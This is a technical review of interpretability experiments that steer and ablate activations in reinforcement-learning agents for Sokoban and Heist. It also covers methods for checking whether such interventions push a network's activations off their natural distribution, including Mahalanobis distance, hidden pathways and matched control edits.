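Three attempts would raise the scores even if deadlocks played no part. If each attempt succeeded independently at the average rate, the chance of at least one success would be

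$$1 - (1 - 0.493)^3 \approx 87\%$$

for boxes and about 20% for the agent. These are close to the reported scores, so the increase isn't evidence that deadlocks caused the failures. Scoring safe and unsafe directions separately would test that explanation.

The study has no random-direction control, but a rough calculation gives a baseline. If an edit made the agent equally likely to choose each of the four directions, at least one of three attempts would succeed 58% of the time. The box score is well above this, so random choice alone probably doesn't explain it. The agent score is well below 58%, which suggests that the edit usually left the agent's action unchanged.

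### How long an edit lasts

At each of the three ticks in a move, the forget gate $f$ shrinks an edit to the cell state. If the edit didn't change the gates, a fraction $f^3$ of it would remain after one move, or 73% for $f = 0.9$ and 12.5% for $f = 0.5$.

An addition repeated at every move can accumulate. Under the same assumption, Bush and colleagues' "never" vectors would approach a total of

$$\frac{w}{1 - f^3}$$

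which is about $3.7w$ for $f = 0.9$ and $1.1w$ for $f = 0.5$. The vector they add therefore doesn't give the full size of the disturbance. Taufeeque and colleagues' edit can't build up in this way, because it adds nothing to a logit that is already at $\alpha$.

The update also limits how large a cell value can get without an edit. Each tick adds between −1 and 1, so with a constant $f$ the value can't exceed $1/(1-f)$ in magnitude, or 2 for $f = 0.5$. An edit that takes the value past this limit is certainly off-distribution.

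In the real network, the gates do react, so later ticks can extend an inserted plan or erase it. Bush and colleagues' examples show the network extending the plan. After four moves with the edits active, the probe decoded a long route that included squares they hadn't edited. The edited squares are weak evidence, since the edit directly changes what the probe reads there, but the unedited squares suggest that the network built on the inserted moves.

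Whether the agent keeps following an inserted plan after the edits stop seems to depend on how good the alternatives are. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent usually abandoned a suboptimal inserted plan. In one nearly empty level, they edited the box's direction on the first four moves, and the agent followed each edit. On the fifth move, without an edit, it switched to a shorter route. In another level with two equally good paths, editing only the first move was enough to keep the agent on the chosen path. Without the edit, it went right for three steps, then turned back and went left.

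These examples don't show whether an abandoned plan faded or the network actively replaced it. Measuring the edited logit at every tick after the last edit would help. A steady decline regardless of the level would suggest fading, while a sudden drop when a better route appeared would suggest replacement.

An inserted plan can also survive when it is worse than the alternative. In later work on the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues started one level with two partial paths in the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network completed both, then kept the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, the network kept the shorter one. In this level, the outcome depended on how close each path was to completion and how strong its activations were, rather than on its total length.

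### Editing channels instead of probe directions

In the later work, Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the labelled channels directly, without a probe. They measured how often they could make the agent take an alternative action on 10,000 transitions.

| What they edited | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe direction | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
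| Agent-movement probe direction | 20.7% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Next-action channels, marking the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next-action channels, covering all squares | 99.7% |

The probe figures are identical to the earlier best-case scores, which came from hard levels, but the later work uses medium levels unless otherwise stated. The gap of 3.8 percentage points for boxes could therefore be due to level difficulty as much as to the method, though the 32.5-point gap for the agent is harder to explain by level difficulty.

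Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes also putting weight on channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive the action. Suppose one channel controls the agent's move and another merely copies it. If a probe weights both equally, an edit that raises its logit by 6 would raise each channel by 3. If the controlling channel must rise by at least 4 to change the move, the edit fails, although raising that channel alone by 6 would have worked. A low score can therefore mean that the edit mostly missed the variable the network uses.

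But the variable might also matter only in some states. Taufeeque and colleagues say that agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that they didn't exclude transitions where it is. If the channel edit worked every time the channels mattered and never otherwise, the channels would matter in 53.2% of transitions. If the same share of transitions were relevant to the probe edit, it would have succeeded in about 39% of those. This explanation could account for the channels' modest score, but not for the probe's much lower one unless the two sets of transitions differ a lot. Scoring pushing and non-pushing moves separately would show how much each explanation contributes.

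The Agent-Shortcut results also suggest that agent directions matter in some states. In these levels, the agent has to choose a walking route before it reaches any boxes, and Bush and colleagues' agent-direction edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of them. Their network was different and they edited several squares repeatedly, so the levels alone don't explain the gap from 7.1%. Still, the low score doesn't show that the network has no use for a planned walking route.

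The highest scores in the table come from overwriting the next-action channels. One set of these channels picks out the agent's next move on its own square, another spreads that signal over the whole board, and the final layers turn it into an action. Success here supports the channels' labels, but it is weak evidence about planning, because overwriting the action logits directly would succeed every time, even in a network that never plans ahead.

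Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that these channels are completely responsible for the next action. The edits show that the channels can determine the action, much as one large activation could redirect the maze agent. To show that the agent needs the channels to choose properly, the experimenters would also have to remove the information in them.

Scoring a single action can't show whether an edit changed the agent's plan or only overwrote one move. If an edit forces the agent up while the path channels still hold a plan to go right, the agent may resume the old plan on the next move. A better test would be to edit the network once, then compare the next ten moves with both the inserted plan and the original one. The two plans would need to be about equally good, because the network often replaces a worse plan even after a successful edit.

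## Offsets and zeroed regions in an agent with several goals

The edits to the Sokoban agent wrote particular moves on particular squares. A much cruder edit, adding the same number to every activation in a layer, can change which object a key-collecting agent goes for. Zeroing the activations for part of a maze can also keep that agent away from that part. Both results come from a University of Cape Town master's thesis, summarised in the post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*. The author is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on Manifund, a research-funding site, describes work on interpreting reinforcement-learning models at the same university with the same supervisor, Jonathan Shock.

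In the author's account, strongly negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit, and values near zero mark places it has finished with. If that's right, zeroing a region deletes information about it and also inserts the false information that the agent has nothing left to do there.

### Keys in a fixed order

In the game Heist, the agent walks through a maze to steal a gem behind three coloured locks. *EnvGen* (2024) explains that the agent can open each lock only after the one before it. Each lock needs a key of the same colour, and the order is always blue, green, red and then the gem, though some levels have fewer keys. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) notes that the colours of the walls and background vary between levels.

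The network follows the reduced five-layer design from *Understanding RL Vision*. It trained on an unlimited supply of levels because this small design didn't learn the game from a fixed set. After about 800 million steps, its average reward was 9.99 out of a maximum of 10.

For most of the edits, the author used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of its four arms. The agent could walk straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. This habit is sensible in ordinary levels, where the blue key is the first one the agent needs. The test maze is unusual, though, because the agent presumably never saw keys without locks in training.

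### Negative values where there is work left

The maze agent had dedicated cheese channels, and the author expected to find similar channels for each key. To look for them, the author recorded the same walk through a T-shaped maze four times, changing only the object at the end. The same channels responded to all four objects, but their average activations differed between objects. These averages rose and fell together over the walk, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in the layer called conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer.

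These correlations are weaker evidence for shared channels than they seem, because the agent makes the same moves in all four versions and correlation ignores a constant difference between two curves. If a channel's average fell from −5 to −9 as the agent walked up the corridor, its curve would be nearly the same whatever was at the end. The first layer also contains specialised channels. Five identify blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five identify red keys, and three identify the gem.

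Over whole episodes, strongly negative areas in channel 18 of conv4a follow the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around that object jump to nearly zero. The channel's average over the whole map rises from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collects the objects. The author calls this spatial gating.

The post gives two descriptions of the negative values that are hard to reconcile. It says that they mark areas where the agent needs to go, which implies that zeroing an area should keep the agent away from it. It also says that they suppress future objectives until the agent has completed the earlier ones, which implies that zeroing the red key's area should let the agent pursue the red key early. The agent avoids zeroed areas, which favours the first description.

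### One number added to a whole layer

An offset is the simplest possible steering vector, because every entry is the same:

$$\tilde h_{k,x,y} = h_{k,x,y} + \delta$$

Here $k$ is the channel, $x$ and $y$ are the position, and $\delta$ is the number the experimenter picks. The offset contains no information about where anything is. If the agent still walks competently to the green key, it must be using the natural differences between positions, which the offset doesn't change within the layer.

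The author tried a range of offsets in several layers. The table gives the strongest results in the post.

| Layer | Offset | First object collected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv4a | 0 | blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem, 12.2% |
| conv1a | not stated | gem, 50% |

The agent more often collected nothing at extreme offsets, but it usually still reached some object. A switch from 93% blue to 94% green is far too large and specific to result from general damage. The smaller figures warrant more caution because they are the best results from a sweep and the post's text gives no trial counts.

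According to the author, a positive offset makes the activations resemble those from later in the game. When there are three keys to collect, the average of channel 18 rises by about 3.9 with each key collected. An offset of +4.8 is slightly more than the rise from one key, so it would put the network in roughly the state it reaches after collecting the blue key, when the green key is next.

That fits the green result, but by the same arithmetic, an offset of about +7.9 should send the agent to the red key and +11.8 to the gem. Instead, the rate for the red key peaked at −5.8, and the rate for the gem never rose above about 3% in this layer. This doesn't refute the explanation, because one channel's average from an ordinary level is only a rough guide to the whole layer in the cross maze. But it does suggest that position on a single scale from early to late in the game can't fully explain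 the results. The author is also unsure why negative offsets lead to the red key, and suggests "some kind of wraparound effect".

An offset also poorly reproduces the changes in activations that occur as the agent makes progress. Collecting the blue key raises the activations near that key, while the offset raises them everywhere, including around the red key, the gem and the walls. The effect of steering is reliable, but the author acknowledges that it may work through a pathway that the agent doesn't normally use to select its target.

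One test would be to watch what the agent does after it collects the green key. If the +4.8 offset puts the network in the state that follows collecting the blue key, the agent should continue to the red key and leave the blue one alone. A second test would be to remove the blue key from the maze and leave the network unedited. If the agent then chose the green key about as often as it does with the offset, and took similar routes, the offset and the key's removal would at least have similar effects on behaviour.

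### Zeroing three arms of the maze

The second experiment sets activations to zero in chosen regions. In the post's example, the unedited agent goes to the blue key. After the author zeroes three arms of the cross, the agent goes to the green key in the remaining arm. The reported success rate is 100%.

The strength of this result depends on the number of trials. Using one-sided 95% confidence limits, ten successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and a hundred in a hundred with a rate as low as 97%. Both are well above the 25% expected from an agent choosing arms at random.

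The author then shuffled the objects between the arms. Zeroing an arm still repelled the agent, whichever object was in it. The author used backward elimination to find which channels mattered, starting with all 32 and discarding those the effect didn't need. Zeroing 13 channels was enough to repel the agent every time, and leaving out any one of these lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

These 13 channels are sufficient for the edit, but they may not be the ones that normally guide the agent. If two channels carry the same information, backward elimination may discard either one, so a different order of elimination could produce a different set. Testing the 13 channels on new mazes would show whether the 100% result holds beyond the mazes used to select them.

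Shuffling the objects rules out the possibility that the edit works only on one object, such as the blue key. But it can't show whether zeroing marks an arm as finished or blinds the agent to whatever is in the arm, as the buzzsaw edit partly blinded the CoinRun agent. Either would steer the agent away from the arm regardless of the object.

The reverse edit would distinguish between them. The experimenter could copy strongly negative values from an arm with a key into the same channels for an empty arm. If those values mean that something is left to do, the agent should walk into the empty arm. The experimenter could take the values from the corridor leading to the key, outside the area where the network responds to the key itself, to avoid copying an image of the key along with them.

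### When zero is a message

If a value of −12 means that a region is unfinished and −1 means that it is finished, the usual replacements have quite different meanings.

| Replacement in an unfinished region | Value | Meaning in this code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −12 | unfinished |
| Zero | 0 | finished |
| Mean over whole episodes | perhaps −6 | halfway between the two |
| Value from another unfinished region | −12 | unfinished |
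| Value from the same region after the agent has collected the object | −1 | finished |

Zeroing is nearly the same as the intervention in the table's last row, which is activation patching from a later stage of the game. No intervention in the table leaves the region's status blank, because every value in this code represents some status. The author writes that the agent avoids zeroed regions because the signal marking them as worth visiting is gone. That is accurate, but the network would also represent a completed region by the absence of that signal.

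If zeros in these channels mark a region as finished, zeroing them there should make the agent treat the region as finished. This is useful for testing the code because it gives a much sharper prediction than an edit that only deletes information. But if the agent wanders without collecting anything when the channels are zeroed across the whole map, that doesn't show they are necessary for navigation. An agent that could navigate perfectly well might behave the same way if every part of the maze appeared to be finished.

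### Whether negative values reach the later layers

This account depends on later layers receiving the negative values, which isn't guaranteed. A rectifier turns both −12 and 0 into 0. If a rectifier directly follows conv4a and no skip connection bypasses it, replacing −12 with zero doesn't change what later layers receive. Zeroing a region could then have an effect only by removing positive values there, and the negative areas would be visible in the activations but have no role of their own at that point in the network.

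The order of pooling and rectification matters in networks that use L2 pooling, which replaces each small block of values with the square root of their average square. A block of −12s becomes 12, so a large negative value passes through a later rectifier as a large positive one. The next table shows what each operation does to a block of identical values.

| Region and edit | Value in the block | After a rectifier alone | After L2 pooling and a rectifier |
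| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfinished, no edit | −12 | 0 | 12 |
| Finished, no edit | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfinished, zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfinished, offset +4.8 | −7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Finished, offset +4.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Unfinished, offset −5.8 | −17.8 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Finished, offset −5.8 | −6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |

With L2 pooling, the author's account works, except that only the size of the activation would matter, not its sign. An offset in either direction would then make a finished region look less finished, which could be the kind of wraparound the author suspects. With a rectifier alone, the positive offset would create activity in finished regions, and something else would have to explain why zeroing repels the agent.

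The post doesn't specify the pooling, but a quick check of the released code should settle it. An experiment could also test it by zeroing only the negative values in an arm, then only the positive ones. If the negative values encode the signal, zeroing them should repel the agent, and zeroing the positive values should have much less effect.

### A normal value in an abnormal pattern

The paper treats the zeroing results as stronger causal evidence than the other edits because zero is within the normal range of the activations. This is fair as far as single activations go, since the network often produces values close to zero for finished regions in ordinary play.

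The normal range of activations depends on the stage of the game. Zero may be common in an arm that the agent has cleared and very rare in one with an uncollected key. Pooling activations from whole episodes hides this difference because late frames contain many values near zero. A stricter check would compare the edited values with natural ones from the same kind of region at the same stage.

The combination of regions is a bigger problem. If each of the four objects can be finished or unfinished, there are 16 combinations. In an ordinary level with all four objects, the agent has to collect them in order and the gem ends the episode, so only four of the 16 occur: nothing collected, blue collected, blue and green collected, or all three keys collected.

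Zeroing three arms leaves one unfinished, which can happen in four ways.

| Only unfinished arm | What the zeroed arms imply | Occurs in ordinary play? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue key | green, red and gem collected | no |
| Green key | blue, red and gem collected | no |
| Red key | blue, green and gem collected | no |
| Gem | blue, green and red collected | yes |

The post's main example is the second row. Each activation may be within its normal range, but together they imply that the agent has already stolen the gem while the green key is still uncollected. The last row is a natural comparison. If zeroing redirects the agent as reliably in the impossible cases as in the possible one, the network probably handles each region separately, and the strange combination does little harm. The reported 100% is evidence for this, if the tests covered all four cases.

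Contradictions can also arise between channels. The author zeroes only 13 of the 32 channels, so the other 19 keep responding to the key in the arm. In ordinary play, the key disappears from the image when the agent collects it, so all 32 channels change together. Zeroing also gives every cell in the region the same value and may leave a sharp edge at its border, whereas natural maps would presumably vary more gradually. Joint measures of distance could detect these patterns, which checking each activation against its own range would miss.

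Patching would avoid most of these difficulties for objects that the agent can collect. The experimenter would run the network on the same maze with the blue key removed and the agent in the same place, then copy all 32 channels for the blue arm into the run with the key. The copied values would include whatever small variations normally accompany a finished region. If patching had the same effect as zeroing, the flat zeros would be a harmless simplification.

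### Single cells beyond the 99.9th percentile

The author also tried edits like the one that redirected the maze agent, clamping one channel at one position and recording which object the agent pursued. The maze was a fork with each of the four objects at the end of a different arm. In conv4a, different ranges of values in the same channel redirected the agent to different objects. The author takes this as evidence that the size of an activation helps specify the target.

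Most of the successful edits, however, needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The author says these edits exploit structure in the learned weights and don't reproduce the network's ordinary operation.

A percentile is useful because it can be compared across channels with different scales. A multiple of the usual peak works for the maze agent's channel 55 but makes little sense for a channel that runs from −20 to 2.

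A percentile threshold doesn't show how far an edit exceeds it. If the 99.9th percentile is 3, values of 3.1 and 30 are both above it, although the network may occasionally produce the first and never the second. A rare value may also be natural. A channel with 64 positions would produce a value above its 99.9th percentile about once every 16 frames on average, and those might be the frames in which the agent is about to pick up a key. Looking at the natural frames with the highest activations would show whether the channel ever has the role that the edit suggests.

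In the published example, clamping one position to a high value draws the agent towards it, yet in the spatial-gating account, strongly negative values mark the places to visit. Both could be true if the network uses the size of an activation and ignores its sign, as it would with L2 pooling. Otherwise, the high value probably attracts the agent through a different mechanism from the one the author found in ordinary play.

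### A check with sparse autoencoders

The shared channels might be misleading if each one mixes several unrelated signals. Each key could have its own signal, spread across many channels, that inspecting one channel at a time would miss. To test this, the author trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of units, called latents, while keeping most latents at zero.

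In the standard version, the autoencoder turns the activations $h$ into latents $z$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \max(0,\ W h + b), \qquad \hat h = V z + c$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the autoencoder use fewer latents at a time. If the network has a separate signal for the blue key, the autoencoder may describe the activations with the fewest latents by giving that signal its own.

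Conv3a and conv4a had five autoencoders each. Each autoencoder had four latents per channel, so 128 for a layer with 32 channels, and processed each position of the activation map separately. When the reconstructed activations replaced the real ones, the agent kept 102% of its performance for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a, so the reconstructions preserved what the agent needs.

No separate latent emerged for each object. The author clamped latents at single positions, as with the original channels, and individual latents again redirected the agent to several objects, depending on the clamped value. The post concludes that the network really does share channels between objects.

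This is some evidence for that conclusion, but a very accurate autoencoder can also fail to separate anything. It could use one latent for the positive part of each channel and another for the negative part. That would take only 64 of the 128 latents and reproduce the layer perfectly, and the latents would show the same patterns as the channels. The sparsity penalty discourages this only if a sparser description exists and $\lambda$ is large enough. The autoencoders explained close to 100% of the variation, which could mean that the penalty was weak.

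Reporting how many latents are active at once, and how closely each one matches a single channel, would show whether the autoencoders learned a new representation or mostly copied the original channels. It would also help to train several autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. If separate latents for the keys still didn't appear as the reconstructions became sparser, the case for shared channels would be considerably stronger.

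Clamping the latents has the same weakness as clamping the channels, because most of the values that worked are outside the normal range. The author's observations of unedited episodes don't have this problem, but most come from a single checkpoint. The general pattern of negative areas persists through training, but the roles of particular channels drift, so channel 18 may do something else in an earlier or later checkpoint.

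## Checks for off-distribution interventions in policy networks

The quickest way to see whether an edited activation is unusual is to compare it with the values it takes in the unedited agent. The experimenter runs that agent through many episodes, records the activation, and checks where the edited value falls in the recorded distribution. This would flag the +5.5 in the maze agent's channel 55, and in the key-collecting study it showed that most of the single-cell edits were beyond the 99.9th percentile. But the check treats each activation separately, so it misses combinations of ordinary values that the network never produces.

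### Measuring unusual combinations

The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. Let $a$ be the edited vector of activations, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the mean and covariance matrix of the natural ones. The distance is

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For two activations $x$ and $y$ with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.95, it becomes

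$$D(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{x^2 - 1.9\,xy + y^2}{1 - 0.95^2}}$$

The point (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.0 and the point (2, −2) about 12.6, although every coordinate is two standard deviations from its mean. The two activations nearly always move together, so their difference $x - y$ has a standard deviation of only 0.32. At (2, −2) the difference is 4, or 12.6 standard deviations.

A Mahalanobis distance $D$ means little without the number of activations, $d$. The average of $D^2$ over natural states is $d$, so a typical natural state is at a distance of about $\sqrt d$, which is 5.7 for 32 activations and 64 for 4,096. Rather than compare the edited state's distance with $\sqrt d$, it is safer to compute $D$ for natural states that weren't used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and report the percentage that are at least as far from $\mu$ as the edited state.

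Estimating the covariance can also be difficult. The maze agent's steering layer has 32,768 activations, so the covariance matrix has about 537 million distinct entries, and inverting it requires more than 32,768 observations. Consecutive frames of an episode are nearly identical, so they add less information than the same number of independent observations would. Estimating the covariance of only the 128 channels at one position is much easier, but the check then misses contradictions between positions, such as cheese in two places.

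Mean ablation can produce unnatural states with a low Mahalanobis distance, so a low distance is not enough to show that a state is natural. Suppose two units are usually both near 4 or both near 6. Their mean, (5, 5), has a distance of zero, although the network never produces it. Measuring the distance to the nearest natural state would catch this.

*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the measure to the features of trained Atari agents, but to detect anomalous game states rather than edited activations. It adds a robust version because noise can make the ordinary one ineffective.

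### When an unusual state is harmless

A large distance doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. If the next layer uses only the sum $x + y$, it receives 0 from (2, −2), exactly as it would from (0, 0). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, regard this kind of divergence as harmless to many claims. If $\psi$ is the rest of the network and $X$ a set of natural activations, a change $v$ is in the "behavioural null-space" when

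$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Such a change can't affect a conclusion about the agent's action on those inputs, but it could mislead someone studying a unit between the change and the output, because that unit's activation may change even if the output doesn't.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind, or when it causes a dormant change that affects behaviour only in contexts the experimenter didn't test. They illustrate hidden pathways with four activations $h$ that feed three rectified units:

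$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network adds up the three units and classifies the input as A if the total, or score, is positive. There are two kinds of A input, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two kinds of B input, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The steering vector from B to A is the mean A input minus the mean B input, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

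| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First kind of B plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second kind of B plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector makes the network respond to both kinds of B as it does to A. For the first kind, it does this only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the output would think the vector had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A.

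Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited state onto the region between natural A states, and note that the score then no longer indicates A. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from the divergence. But both edited states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint between the two kinds of A, and the network gives that point a score of 0 too. The projection therefore also removes the effect for the second kind of B, which had used unit 1 as natural A inputs do. A maze agent could have the same problem, since no maze produces the average of two cheese maps.

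The paper illustrates a dormant change by adding a context value and a third class, C. After the edit to the first kind of B, the network chooses A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the edit, it wouldn't choose C until the value exceeded 1.25. Someone who tested only low values would conclude that the edit had no side effects. For an agent, the contexts are the positions it meets later in the episode, so an edit that looks clean at one fork may have side effects at another.

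### How often interventions leave the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues also prove that copying some activations from one input and keeping the rest from another can produce an unnatural state, unless every combination of individually possible values already occurs naturally. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The proof shows that this happens for some pairs of inputs, but not that a typical patch ends up far from the natural states.

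They then tested three kinds of intervention on Llama-family language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding mean-difference vectors, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping a learned set of directions between inputs. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the natural points would have to move, on average, to match the edited ones. For all three interventions, the edited states diverged from natural states more than two sets of natural states did from each other. This shows that divergence is common, but not how much of it is harmful.

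Their remedy is for the third method, distributed alignment search. It learns which directions carry a hypothesised variable by training the swaps to produce the predicted output. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for unnatural results:

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

Here $\hat h$ is the edited state and $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the average of natural states that have the variable values the edit is meant to produce. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding this penalty with a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the rate at which swaps had the predicted effect.

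They also tried a version on small classifiers with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise. Training on the penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, against 0.032 for training on outputs alone, and swaps succeeded over 99% of the time with both. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence correlated with higher success on classes left out of training, with a slope of −0.34 and an $R^2$ of 0.73. The correlation is strong, but at that slope the 0.025 gap between the two methods corresponds to a small effect, less than one percentage point of success.

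Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. They also have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. Their appendix offers an approximate test that needs no retraining and would suit a game agent. For the cheese vector, the experimenter would take the natural no-cheese states nearest to the edited state, fit a flat surface through them, and find the part of the edited state that lies off that surface. The experimenter would then add that part to natural states from many other mazes. If the action probabilities hardly change, the part is probably harmless, at least in mazes like those tested. Grant and colleagues did not test any reinforcement-learning policy.

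### A tool that flags unusual patches

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applies these ideas in a library for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The library fits a mean and covariance to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2. It calls a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in reward, and harmless otherwise. It automatically warns the user if the reliability score, the share of components without a pernicious patch, is below 0.7. With 64 components, the warning appears when at least 20 have a pernicious patch.

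The threshold of 2 is probably much too low. Nadaf says it is in standard deviations, but the printed formula doesn't adjust for the number of activations, which is 4,096 in both models the library was tried on. A typical natural activation vector would then have a distance of about 64, so the library would flag nearly everything and the label would depend only on the size of the effect.

Even with a better threshold, the label "pernicious" would be too strong. A patch that removes information the network uses should also have a large effect, so an unusual state with a large effect needs a closer look but isn't necessarily misleading. Nadaf tested the library on two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork and ArmoRM, but reports no results for this check.

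### Repeating the edit with other replacements

No published study appears to compare zero, mean and resample ablation on the same component of a reinforcement-learning policy. Meyes and colleagues varied the size and position of the group of units they removed, for example 120 units or 30% of a layer, but not the replacement value. The maze and Sokoban studies each used more than one replacement. However, in the maze study, Turner and colleagues judged the effect of zeroing channel 55 by eye and measured only the effect of resampling. The Sokoban team averaged the whole hidden state but recomputed only selected channels.

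The maze agent would be a good test case for filling this gap. Experimenters could replace the activations in its eleven cheese channels with zeros, per-position means, and values from other mazes in turn, and measure the same action probabilities at the same decision squares each time.

Researchers have made such comparisons in language models. In July 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported that the score of a circuit, a set of components thought to produce a behaviour, depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Seven earlier studies had each used a different procedure. Later that year, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* found that zeroing activations hurt performance more than replacing them with their means, so a circuit needed more components to keep its performance when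 the rest was zeroed. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* had found the reverse in image classifiers.

How closely the results of zero and mean ablation agree seems to depend partly on how far a component's mean is from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from the two methods across grammatical tests. The correlation between the drops was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models with means very close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often well away from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found similar results from the two methods. Removing five attention heads from a Llama model lowered its performance on maths problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a gap well within the variation between samples.

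This suggests checking a policy network's mean activations first. Zero ablation and mean ablation should have very different effects in channel 7 of the maze agent's last convolutional layer, which is never near zero, but they may have almost the same effect in a channel that is near zero most of the time.

Even when zero and mean ablation agree, the effect may not be specific to the selected units. In the grammar study, mean-ablating the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%. Mean ablation also isn't always the better choice. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used zeros because its results varied more with means.

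Resampling tests something different from both. As McGrath and colleagues point out, mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many activations. The made-up unit ranges from 4 to 6 and makes the agent jump when it exceeds 4.5. Inserting its mean of 5 never stops the jump, but if the values are spread evenly, a resampled value stops it a quarter of the time. A single draw would usually miss the effect, so resampling needs many draws.

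If an effect appears with all three replacements, it is probably not caused by the special properties of zero. But all three can miss a component that has a backup and can leave the edited channels inconsistent with the unedited ones. When the results differ, the difference may show what the component carries. For example, if resampling from mazes with the same cheese position has little effect but zeroing has a large one, the network may depend on the component's usual activation level or on the cheese position it encodes. Moving the cheese in the source maze would help to tell which.

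### Starting from natural strengths

A strength sweep shows whether an effect begins within the natural range. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which studies robot policies, multiplies a feature by a coefficient $\alpha$. A coefficient of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, values above 1 amplify it, and negative values reverse it. A single curve can therefore show the effects of both ablation and steering.

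Multiplying an activation can't create a feature where there is none, because $\alpha \times 0 = 0$. To make a mouse visit an empty square, the experimenter has to add to the activation or set it, as in the sweep proposed for channel 55. Either way, marking where the natural range ends makes the strengths on the curve easier to interpret.

An effect that starts only at high strengths is ambiguous, as with channel 55. An effect that starts at natural strengths is easier to trust, but it could still depend on an unnatural combination of values, like the point (2, −2), where neither value is extreme on its own.

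### Control edits of equal size

The random numbers that broke the maze agent's policy were a weak control because they didn't resemble any real difference between inputs. Better controls come from changes in the game that shouldn't affect the decision, such as moving a distant wall or changing the colour of the maze. The experimenter would compute a steering vector for each change and scale it to the same length as the cheese vector.

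The control edits should produce states about as unusual as those the real edit produces. Matching the edits' length isn't enough, because (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same length but can have very different Mahalanobis distances. If the real edit were no different from 19 such controls, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only 5% of the time.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a control of this kind for ablation. It compares zeroing features chosen for their link to events in a robot's task with zeroing random features that are also active in ordinary runs but aren't among the top choices. Zeroing inactive features would do nothing, so using them as the control would make any other ablation look specific. Active features can still differ a lot in how strongly they activate, so matching the two groups on typical activation would make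 the comparison fairer.

A control can also make a null result more informative. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) steers a language model, trained by reinforcement learning, along the direction that encodes whose turn it is in a game. The output did not switch between X's moves and O's at any layer or strength. Random vectors of the same length did disrupt the output at extreme strengths, so the null result can't be due to edits failing to reach the computation. The result still applies only to that direction, and the model could determine the move from turn information stored elsewhere.

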